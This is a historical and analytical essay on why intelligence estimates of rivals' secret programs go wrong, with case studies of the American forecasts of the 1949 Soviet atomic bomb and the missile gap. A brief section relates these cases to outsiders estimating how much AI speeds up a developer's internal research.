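# Errors in Intelligence Estimates of Rivals' Secret Programs

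## What an intelligence estimate is and how it can be wrong

An intelligence estimate is a formal judgment by an intelligence service about something it cannot observe directly, such as a rival's progress on a weapon or its plans for using one. Governments ask for estimates because rivals hide what matters most and decisions about budgets, treaties and wars cannot wait until the secrets come out. Some of the best-known estimates were badly wrong. American analysts thought the Soviet Union would probably test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but it did so in 1949. In the late 1950s they forecast far more Soviet long-range missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build, and in the 1960s they forecast too few. They missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War of 1991. In 2002 they described Iraqi weapons programs that no longer existed.

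*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) uses an example to show the difference between a fact and an estimate. Sherman Kent, a historian, chaired the CIA board that produced national estimates from 1952 to 1967. In his example, an officer reports on photographs from a reconnaissance flight. The officer first describes a new airfield at a certain spot, with a runway 10,000 feet long. This is about as close to fact as intelligence gets, because the camera recorded it. The officer then says the airfield is almost certainly military. This is an estimate, because the officer infers it from the aircraft parked there and the look of the buildings. Kent put the strength of such a case at about 90 percent. Finally, the officer says the owners will probably lengthen the runways sooner or later. This is also an estimate, but there is almost no evidence for it, and perhaps nobody can know the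 answer, since the owners may not have decided.

Estimates cover the present and the past as well as the future. In 2007, US agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program four years earlier. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, count this judgment as an estimate because the agencies did not know whether it was true, even though somebody in Tehran did.

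### Who writes a National Intelligence Estimate

The most formal American estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed judgment of all the US intelligence agencies on one question, with dissents recorded. General Walter Bedell Smith created the series after taking over the CIA in October 1950, so the early estimates of the Soviet bomb predate it.

*Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, describes the slow modern procedure for producing an estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, sends the agencies a paper that sets out the questions and divides up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from every agency then argue over the text, sometimes at great length, before the agency heads and the Director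 approve it. The finished estimate goes to the President, senior policymakers and the House and Senate intelligence committees.

The conclusions count as the Director's official position. An agency that disagrees can state its own view in the text or in a footnote. Smith established at the start that the agency chiefs could not outvote him and that he could not make them sign.

Two weaknesses of the procedure matter for the cases. First, a dissent can carry little weight with readers even when the estimate includes it. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) reports that the opening summary of the 2002 NIE on Iraq gave 42 paragraphs to the main view and a two-paragraph box to the doubts about Iraq's nuclear program. Second, agreement among the agencies is weaker evidence than it looks. Senior intelligence officials who reviewed the Iraq work in 2004 found that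 the people who draft NIEs are usually the same analysts whose earlier papers the NIE draws on (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). When the agencies all agree, they may all be relying on the same reports.

### Capability and intention, likelihood and confidence

Capability is what a rival could do, and intention is what it has decided to do. If the imaginary state of Ruritania keeps fifty transport ships in a harbor facing a hostile neighbor, an analyst can work out from the ships' size in photographs that they could carry 20,000 soldiers across the strait. But no photograph shows whether the government means to send the ships. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass made the same point about nuclear weapons on the website Good Authority. Analysts can estimate a country's ability to build a bomb from its technologies and materials, but its leaders may not yet know whether they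 want one, or how soon.

Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable a judgment is, while a confidence level is an agency's rating of the evidence behind it. Suppose two teams of analysts each put the chance of a Ruritanian missile test this year at 70 percent. One team has photographs of the launch site, intercepted orders for fuel and a ten-year record of earlier tests. The other has a single informant whom nobody has been able to check. The first team can report high confidence, but the second can report only low confidence. One new report should barely change the first team's figure but could easily halve the second's.

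Both ideas depend on writers and readers using words in the same way, and for a long time they did not. In March 1951 an NIE called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.

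The agencies now have an official scale for expressing likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines "likely" or "probable" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers kept confusing the two.

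Confidence levels have no such scale. The National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, reported that most agencies accepted three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria for each. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception.

High confidence also does not guarantee that a judgment is correct. In 2005, US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Two years later they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had stopped its weapons program in the fall of 2003. Both judgments could be true, since a government can stop work on weapons and still intend to build them, and in 2007 the agencies added that Iran was at least keeping the option open. But a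 reader of the 2005 estimate would probably not have guessed that the program had been idle for two years.

### What it takes to build an atomic bomb

Most of the cases involve the atomic bomb. A country that wants one needs uranium, which it can mine or buy. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, but more than 99 percent is uranium-238, which cannot.

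A country can get material for a bomb by enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need a few percent, and a bomb typically uses about 90. Enrichment is slow and expensive because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are isotopes (forms of the same element that differ in weight) that behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by barely more than one percent. The country can instead run uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. With either material, it still needs a working design for a device that makes the chain reaction run fast enough to explode before the material blows itself apart.

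Some of these steps are easier to see from outside than others. Mines, reactors and large enrichment plants take up land and employ thousands of people, while a design team fits into a few buildings. Producing the enriched uranium or plutonium usually takes the longest, so analysts tend to estimate when a rival will have its first bomb from how much ore it has, what plants it is building and when they will run. An analyst who knows only the ore supply can still estimate the maximum number of bombs.

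Intention is much harder to infer from the same evidence. A civilian power program needs ore and reactors, and often enrichment plants. Enriching uranium for a power reactor takes more than half the work of enriching it to bomb grade. Two countries with the same kind of plant can intend different uses for it, and either can change its plans later without altering the plant.

### Four things to get wrong

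An estimate of a secret program can be wrong about whether the program exists, how large it is, how far along it is, or which technical route it takes. An underestimate is a judgment that a rival's program is smaller, slower or less advanced than it is. An overestimate is the opposite error, and the term also covers judging that a program exists when it does not.

A single estimate can be too high in one respect and too low in another. Suppose analysts find a reactor in Ruritania, conclude that the government is trying to produce plutonium at that one site, and expect a bomb in three years. In fact, Ruritania has abandoned the reactor and is enriching uranium at four hidden sites, where the machinery keeps breaking down, and a bomb is eight years away. The analysts are right that there is a program, but they have underestimated its size, overestimated its progress, and are wrong about how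 Ruritania is trying to build a bomb. Whether they underestimated Ruritania depends on which of these matters to the person asking.

An error about the route to a bomb is not in itself an overestimate or an underestimate, but it tends to produce other errors. Analysts who expect a rival to use plutonium look for reactors and may overlook a building that houses enrichment machinery. Errors can also cancel out. If analysts assume a rival has twice as many plants as it does, each half as productive as it really is, they may predict the right year for the first bomb and trust a method that will fail next time. A correct date is therefore weak evidence that the analysts understood the program.

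### Why the famous failures are a poor sample

The well-known cases don't show that intelligence services are usually wrong about secret weapons, because failures are more likely to become well known. Nobody opens an inquiry into a correct estimate, but when an estimate fails badly, legislators hold hearings, officials commission a review and historians later write books.

Suppose an agency issues 200 estimates of foreign weapons programs and gets 180 right, and the legislature investigates ten of the twenty that were wrong. A citizen who reads all ten reports will learn about ten errors and no successes. The citizen still won't know the base rate, which is how often something turns out to be true across all similar cases, before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. In this example, one estimate in ten is wrong, but nobody could work that out from reports that cover only the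 errors, however many they read.

The US agencies could not have supplied the figure either, because they had never systematically scored the accuracy of their estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser found in 2014. Review teams graded how analysts had written their reports, and post-mortems covered why particular estimates had failed, but neither produces an accuracy rate. Whether Congress holds hearings depends more on how much an event shocked people than on the quality of the analysis. It held them in 2011 after the Arab Spring uprisings, which few people had foreseen and which surprised even the region's own leaders. Outside researchers have since tried to measure accuracy, and Bollfrass reported in his Good Authority article that well over 90 percent of British and American nuclear estimates were correct.

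The famous cases may also mislead readers about whether estimates are more often too high or too low. A rival's bomb test reveals an underestimate. An overestimate can go undetected for decades, because a government with no secret program has difficulty proving that it has none, and may not want to. But an overestimate that helps to start a war will draw more scrutiny than almost any other kind of error. It isn't obvious which kind of error, if either, is overrepresented among the famous cases.

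Luck makes estimates even harder to judge. In the table of odds that Kent proposed, "probable" stood for about 75 percent. An analyst who used the word perfectly would be wrong one time in four, so a single miss cannot show whether the analyst reasoned badly or was unlucky. Counting hits also rewards analysts for hiding their doubt, as Friedman and Zeckhauser worked out in their 2012 paper. Suppose an analyst thinks a ruler is 60 percent likely to survive the year. If she predicts survival and gets a point for being right, she can expect 0.6 points. If she gives the honest odds of 60 to 40, and gets whatever share she placed on the actual outcome, she can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points.

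A detailed history of one failure can show how it happened, including which piece of evidence misled people and which assumption nobody checked, but it cannot show how often such mistakes occur.

### The question about AI

Companies that develop AI now pose a similar problem. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) already lists AI first among technological challenges. Outsiders would like to know, for example, a developer's internal research speedup, which is how much faster its research goes because its own AI systems do part of the work. A company has a speedup of two if it makes as much progress in six months as the same staff and computers would have made in a year without the AI's help.

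The company can keep most of the evidence secret, including its unreleased systems. Even its own staff have to estimate the figure, because they can't observe the same company doing the same research without AI, and people disagree about how to measure it. Governments, competitors and the public have less evidence. The question is how far wrong these outsiders are likely to be, and in which direction, judging by the record on secret weapons, and what the consequences of an error in either direction would be for them.

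## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949: expected in 1953, tested in 1949

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American analysts had been forecasting the test for almost three years. By that summer they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one.

### The forecasts

The first forecast was one paragraph in a general paper on Soviet weapons, dated October 31, 1946. It came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, the analytical office of the organization that became the CIA in 1947. The office thought the Soviet Union would probably produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. It warned that looking so far ahead was "at best educated guesswork" and that it had relied partly on America's own experience. At the end of 1947, a joint committee of the intelligence agencies, under a CIA chairman,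 took over the forecasts and began reporting about twice a year.

| Date of forecast | Earliest possible | Most probable |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 1946 | None given | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 15, 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| September 20, 1949 (after the test) | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

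Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate. None of them allowed for a test in 1949. The 1946 range began only four months after the actual test, but by July 1948 analysts had chosen a single most probable date almost four years after it.

The extra precision did not come from new evidence. In December 1947 analysts wrote that they could not estimate a probable date. Seven months later they had one, and the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent it to President Truman. His memo, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), opens by stating that nothing received since December required a change in the argument. He added that analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project what they knew into the future. Congress's committee on atomic energy had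 been pressing for dates, which may be why analysts gave it one.

### What other people expected

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, basing its estimate, like the Americans, mainly on the supply of uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb program), told Congress at the end of the war that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years, more likely twenty. Truman doubted that they would ever build one.

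Groves had consulted American industrialists. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes a telephone call in May 1945 in which a DuPont official recalled building an ammonia plant in Moscow, where the mechanics were so poor that they let the machinery pound itself to pieces. On June 1, company presidents told a government committee much the same thing, but most of their estimates were shorter than Groves's. The president of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium works like the one at Hanford, in Washington State, if they had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse said about three years for an electromagnetic enrichment plant, if they had German help. The longest estimate was ten years, for another kind of enrichment plant, but the executive who gave it said it could be as little as three if spies supplied the secrets. Groves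 nevertheless became more confident in his own view. In 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if they had received every American blueprint on the day Japan surrendered.

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb expected a rival bomb much sooner. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years at most. In September, 300 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote that another country could probably have one "within a few years". In November the chemist Irving Langmuir told a Senate committee it would take three years. The Los Alamos group advised against using the American program as a guide. The United States had needed six and a half years from the discovery of fission,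 but it had worked without knowing whether a bomb was possible, which Hiroshima had since shown. Many of these scientists had also studied alongside Soviet physicists before the war and thought highly of them.

The scientists were close to right, but they had no information from inside the Soviet program either, and they did not all agree. According to Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, believed in April 1947 that the Soviets were still a decade away from a bomb. Many of those who gave short estimates also wanted international control of atomic energy. The case for it was stronger if the American monopoly would soon end, while a long estimate suited people who wanted to keep the monopoly.

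### How analysts arrived at 1953

Many of the CIA's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly during the war. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. The analysts instead relied on things they thought they could measure.

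Analysts began by estimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had gained control of most of the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, some of it more than 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. Working from prewar geological surveys, analysts estimated in June 1947 that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and reserves of another 2,200 tons. They measured a scarce input to estimate what a rival could do with it, much as people who study AI developers now count chips.

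Analysts also trusted export controls to slow the Soviet program. In April 1946 the United States restricted the sale of vacuum pumps, which stopped an order that the Soviet trading company in New York had just placed, and other restrictions followed. In March 1948 analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were already running close to capacity because they could not get enough laboratory equipment. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir of his years as one of these analysts, Henry Lowenhaupt was unsure whether the controls had slowed the program at all, but he was certain they had pushed Soviet industry to make a wider range of its own equipment.

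The analysts used the American timetable to estimate a date from what they knew about Soviet ore and equipment. Lowenhaupt describes an engineer's method of working out the minimum time a job will take, then judging how far it is likely to slip. The United States had started its first small reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, about thirty-one months later. In June 1947 the analysts thought the Soviets had, at best, a similar small reactor, so they gave January 1950, thirty-one months later, as the "absolute lower limit". They later guessed that the reactor had started in the middle or second half of 1947, and moved their earliest date to mid-1950. They then allowed three years for slippage, which made mid-1953 the expected date.

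The first Soviet reactor had actually started in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. If the Soviets had then taken as long as the Americans, they would have tested a bomb in early August 1949, three weeks before they did. Steury concludes that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviet program, but on these dates it was close. Some of that must be luck, since the Soviets had help from spies and their country had been wrecked by the war. Still, the analysts' estimate would have been close if they had known when the reactor started and had not added three years for delays.

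The analysts could also have found a weakness in the uranium argument without any new information. A shortage of uranium limits how many bombs a country can make, but has much less effect on when it can make the first. The analysts assumed that a Soviet reactor would produce 200 to 400 grams of plutonium from each ton of uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, so a similar bomb would require fifteen to thirty tons of uranium. Two reactors as large as those at Hanford needed about 200 tons to start up, and even by the low estimate of 1947, the Soviets had enough.

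In 1948, after more talks with geologists, analysts concluded that they had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. They raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could make by 1955 to a maximum of 20 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. They did not change their estimated date for the first bomb. This was a reasonable response to news about reserves, but they then needed another reason to expect a delay until 1953. The only new reason in Hillenkoetter's memo is a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

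### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts had better evidence from East Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day, which trucks collected every afternoon for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January other sources had confirmed the story, and the figure had risen to 30 tons a month. The calcium was distilled to make it extremely pure. American companies made three to five tons a year for ordinary uses. German industry had used more than that during the war, in radio tubes and railway bearings, but it had never needed so much calcium that pure.

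Makers of reactor fuel needed pure calcium to produce uranium metal. When heated with a uranium compound, calcium removes the fluorine or oxygen and leaves the metal. Even tiny amounts of some impurities, above all boron, absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor from working.

To check the story, Lowenhaupt and his colleagues asked American manufacturers what other uses calcium had, and their British counterparts made a similar survey. A laboratory in Iowa tested samples from Bitterfeld and found them pure enough for American reactors. An informant with access to the plant's records supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium that had left on July 26, 1947, for Elektrostal, a town about 40 miles east of Moscow. Analysts already had an account of Elektrostal from Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who had gone there for a job interview and then fled to the West. He reported that a team of German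 specialists was processing uranium there on a production scale.

One ton of distilled calcium could yield about two tons of uranium metal. On that basis, the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of metal a month. At that rate, the uranium that analysts thought they had would last less than four years. Either the Soviets had much more uranium than the surveys suggested, or they were making much less than 60 tons a month.

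In their report of June 1947, the analysts recognized that the calcium orders pointed to two large plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. But they called it "particularly significant" that Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of this size. They concluded that the program was going badly and had made only enough metal for a very small reactor. Lowenhaupt later wrote that nobody had considered that the Soviets might know what they were doing and that the American estimate of their uranium might be too low, which he called hubris. The Soviets were unlikely to order calcium month after month for uranium they did not expect to have.

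The analysts had reasons to be careful with the calcium figure. It came from refugees and informants, at least one of whom was selling the same papers to the British and the Americans. It was also a measure of what the Soviets wanted, which may have been more than the plant delivered. Steury writes that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, but Lowenhaupt gives this as the amount the Soviets required. Almost no information came out of the Soviet Union itself about how much uranium Elektrostal was producing.

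The analysts did not question the estimate of reserves in the same way. It looked like hard science because it rested on published geology and expert consultants supported it. The analysts treated the figure as a maximum, but it was a minimum, because prewar surveys covered only the deposits that geologists had found when few people had much use for uranium. They knew that the Soviets were looking for more, because Krebs had told them that a former director of the main Czechoslovak uranium mines was prospecting near Tashkent. According to Steury, the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals by 1946, and Western analysts had no direct evidence that these existed.

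The two figures still differed in mid-1949. By then the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The analysts again relied on the ore estimate and assumed one Hanford-sized reactor, rather than the two implied by the calcium figure. The first Soviet production reactor was smaller than they assumed, at 100 megawatts, but it had started early enough to supply a bomb that summer, sooner than they expected. Others soon followed, and by the mid-1950s they had a total power of perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts, a larger program than the analysts had foreseen.

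### The wrong kind of reactor

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium atoms. Graphite works, and so does heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. By July 1949 American intelligence had proof that the Soviets were producing heavy water on a large scale, but no sign that they were making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department official who circulated that month's estimate within the department, wrote that there were not even low-grade rumors of such graphite.

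If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The analysts kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they had not ruled out graphite. But Arneson described this estimate as the first in which reliable intelligence supported what had been educated guesses, and the best of that intelligence pointed to a later bomb. That intelligence was accurate but misleading, because the Soviets had chosen graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the program, told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker.

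The calcium also contained a clue to this. A graphite reactor needs much purer uranium than a heavy-water reactor does, and the Soviet specifications met the stricter standard, but nobody drew the conclusion. Lowenhaupt thought this was because the Americans had used very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor once they learned to make it, and assumed that the Soviets might do the same.

This is an example of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival will use the same methods, order of steps or reasoning as one's own side. Arneson's note contains another example. Analysts had evidence that the Soviets had finished building what appeared to be a plutonium extraction plant, which suggested that they expected to have plutonium soon. Arneson, writing eight weeks before the Soviets tested a plutonium bomb, suggested instead that the analysts might have misunderstood the evidence, or that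 the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to process in it, as the Americans had done during the war.

Houghton, writing in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, calls Groves's forecast a classic case of the same mistake. The size of the American effort had impressed Groves. One enrichment plant had needed 12,000 construction drawings, and the blueprints for the whole Oak Ridge site in Tennessee would have weighed more than 230 tons. But the Americans had built several kinds of plant at once because they did not know which would work. The Soviets needed only one kind to work, and they could read an official American report, published in 1945, on how the United States had done it.

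### How the United States detected the test

The Soviets did not announce their test, and the United States learned of it from radioactive dust. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether anybody was watching for a Soviet explosion. Nobody was, and that September General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the air force.

An atomic bomb that explodes in the open throws radioactive debris high into the air, and the wind carries it around the world. The air force fitted filter papers to weather planes that already flew regular routes between Japan, Alaska and the North Pole. After each flight, technicians measured the papers' radioactivity. They had issued 111 alerts by the end of August 1949, all with natural causes.

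On September 3, 1949, a filter paper that a plane had carried for three hours at 18,000 feet between Japan and Alaska measured 85 counts of radioactivity a minute. The air force had recently lowered its alert threshold from 100 counts to 50. A second paper from the same plane measured 153. In a history of the episode for the CIA's journal, Northrup and Rock mention a chart left in the analysis center from that Friday's intelligence briefing, which showed 1953 as the most likely year for the first Soviet test.

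Further flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples in two weeks. The products of a nuclear explosion decay at different known rates, so chemists could date the explosion from the proportions that remained. They put it in the last days of August. Navy scientists found the same debris in rainwater from Alaska and Washington, D.C., and the British detected it north of Scotland. Chemical analysis also showed that the bomb had used plutonium.

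On September 9 Hillenkoetter sent Truman a cautious note, the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), which listed four possible causes, including an atomic explosion, which came first, and a volcano near Japan. By the middle of the month nearly all the experts who had seen the data were convinced it was an atomic explosion. Yet on September 20 the Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date. Houghton considers this the clearest demonstration of dysfunction in the CIA. It may show secrecy more than incompetence, since Hillenkoetter's note had gone to very few people and the office's analysts may not have known about the samples. Truman announced the test on September 23, and an argument over whether to build a hydrogen bomb soon followed.

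The detection program had nearly lost its funding. The air force had asked for $30 million for research and development, but a Defense Department research board had forced it to accept far less. By September 16, while chemists were still working on the samples, the board had approved another cut and ordered a stop to further spending, which its chairman then had to reverse. Anyone who trusted the estimates had little reason to hurry, because even the earliest estimated date for a Soviet bomb was still months away. Strauss had wanted a detection system regardless of the estimates.

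Hillenkoetter told Congress's atomic energy committee on October 17, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", arguing that the estimate had been off by only a few months (Burr, 2009). The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the passage that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter was measuring from mid-1950, which his own 1948 memo had called only "remotely possible", and the bomb had come before both dates. A forecast that gives both an earliest and a most probable date lets its author choose afterwards which one to defend.

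### Why the estimate was wrong

Too much confidence in one seemingly solid number is the explanation that best fits the documents. The June 1947 report presents the calcium evidence alongside the reason for discounting it. Willard Machle, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence office, reached a similar view within a month of the test. He complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", which Steury reads as a reference to estimates of Soviet uranium that relied entirely on geology.

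Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, may not have been used to handling information from spies. This is less convincing, because Lowenhaupt and his colleagues worked on the Bitterfeld reports for years and put the results into the estimates of 1948 and 1949 as fast as they could compile them. Burr goes further, writing that the Office of Reports and Estimates failed to consider the calcium. That may be true of its general analysts, but the nuclear specialists considered it at length and gave the geology more weight.

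Steury also points to a lack of attention. The Office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts were busy with the Berlin blockade, the Italian elections and the question of whether the Soviet Union meant to attack the West, on which they were largely right. A committee that investigated the Office in early 1949 criticized it for poor coordination in scientific intelligence. But the specialists who reported regularly on the Soviet bomb, and on nothing else, also predicted 1953, so more attention from other analysts would probably only have spread the same date more widely.

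Houghton puts most of the blame on the loss of central control. During the war, Groves ran all atomic intelligence on Germany and correctly established that there would be no German bomb. Afterwards the work was split among several agencies. The Atomic Energy Commission set up its own intelligence division and withheld information even when the CIA asked for it, and the State Department was slow. Wallace Brode, the first head of the CIA's scientific branch, resigned in October 1948 after a year of such disputes. Machle, who led the work from January 1949, had no more success. His complaint to Hillenkoetter also supports Houghton's explanation, since much of it concerned agencies that would not accept the CIA's authority and CIA collectors who did not serve its analysts. However, Machle was not a neutral witness, because he had spent months fighting for that authority.

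Houghton later turned this argument into a book, but Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, were not persuaded. Timothy McDonnell pointed out that the Americans became sure about Germany only after their armies had reached German scientists and laboratories, which was impossible in Stalin's Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner argued that central control helps only if someone in the government has a better estimate that is not reaching the top, and Houghton had found no such estimate. A powerful chief might have made the mistake worse, since the obvious candidate, Groves, did not expect a Soviet bomb until the 1960s. The calcium evidence supports the reviewers because it reached the people who wrote the estimates.

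A low opinion of Soviet science was common. The physicist Herbert York recalled a joke that the Soviets could not smuggle atomic bombs into American cities in suitcases because they had not yet learned to make a suitcase. This attitude explains Groves's estimate of twenty years better than the CIA's estimate of 1953, which credited the Soviets with far more ability, but it probably made three years of slippage seem natural. Rovner and Nancy Gallagher, another of the reviewers, think the more serious problem was the exclusion of scientists who knew better, many of whom had lost influence by campaigning for international control. Gallagher suggests that Groves and his allies kept up the belief in slow Soviet progress because it helped their case against cooperation. That is hard to prove, and Oppenheimer's guess of a decade shows that consulting more scientists would not necessarily have produced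 a better date.

Finally, the analysts did not know how much the Soviets had stolen. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets details of the bomb's design. Even in July 1950, months after his arrest, the CIA believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Historians still disagree about how much the spying helped. Burr estimates that it saved the Soviets a year or two. If so, without spies they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951. The British forecast of a test in January 1951 would then have been about right, as would the range the Americans gave in October 1946, but the forecast of mid-1953 would still have been about two or three years too late.

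## Soviet missiles, 1955–1976: an overestimate followed by underestimates

Once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, American analysts had to judge how many it could deliver to the United States. They first overestimated its bombers. From 1955 to 1957 they projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. By 1958, U-2 spy plane photographs of aircraft factories had ended the alarm over bombers, but a greater alarm had already begun over intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour.

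### The missile gap

The first forecasts were good. NIEs written between October 1954 and March 1957 forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first ICBMs ready for use in 1960 or 1961, and it had a few in 1961. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, who worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA in those years, dates the errors to the end of 1957. The Soviets had tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October, and Garthoff describes a somewhat panicked reaction in which analysts brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959. In December they forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Americans called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap".

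The agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have. Air Force intelligence gave the highest figures, and those of the State Department and the staff of the Joint Chiefs were close to them. The CIA's figures were in the upper middle of the range. Army and Navy intelligence forecast far fewer missiles and came closest to the truth. In June 1961 the NIE still forecast up to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964, while the Air Force expected up to 1,150 by mid-1965 and 1,450 by mid-1966.

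The intelligence agencies also drew opposite conclusions when Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems that engineers were still trying to fix. The Air Force thought that the tests had stopped because the missile worked, and that the Soviets were already deploying it.

Satellite photographs settled the argument during 1961, and in September the agencies cut their forecasts heavily. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs. Its first model, the SS-6, was so bulky that Soviet leaders had decided to wait for the next one before deploying missiles in large numbers.

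The analysts had estimated what the Soviet Union could build and wrongly treated that as what it would build. They did not know how well the tests had gone, how many missiles the factories could make, or whether Soviet leaders wanted a maximum effort. On each point they leaned toward the worst case, which seemed prudent. Because such assumptions multiply, an analyst who doubles the likely number of factories, the output of each and the months they spend on missiles ends up with eight times the likely total, although no single assumption looks extreme. But even a factor of eight would not turn four missiles into 500. To reach 500, analysts also had to assume that Moscow wanted large numbers of this particular missile, and they could not have learned otherwise from information about factories.

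Meanwhile, US analysts underestimated the Soviet force of missiles that could reach Europe but not America. In February 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed about 250 launchers for these missiles and expected it to stop there, but it built 709. Garthoff considers this a case of mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, so they expected Soviet planners to do the same, but the Soviets faced NATO nuclear forces close to their borders. As late as October 1963, an NIE admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale".

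### The case for erring high

Analysts leaned toward high figures partly on principle. They reasoned that the United States might lose a nuclear war if they underestimated the worst threat, but would only spend more on defense than it needed if they overestimated it. This argument must have been persuasive to people who remembered the surprise of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

The argument can justify preparing for a larger threat, but it doesn't justify believing that the threat is probably larger. A homeowner can sensibly insure a house against fire without thinking that it will probably burn down. Similarly, a president who hears that the Soviets probably have a handful of missiles, with a small chance of a hundred, can still decide to prepare for a hundred. Garthoff points out that whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one was a decision for policymakers,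 and that analysts sometimes made it for them by hedging toward the worst case. A president who doesn't know about the hedge may add a second safety margin.

Garthoff's main objection is that missiles bought as insurance, unlike fire insurance, may increase the danger by leading the rival to build more. American analysts almost always treated Soviet plans as fixed. They rarely considered that their estimates could change the Soviet threat by influencing American policy, and that this could even help make an overestimate come true.

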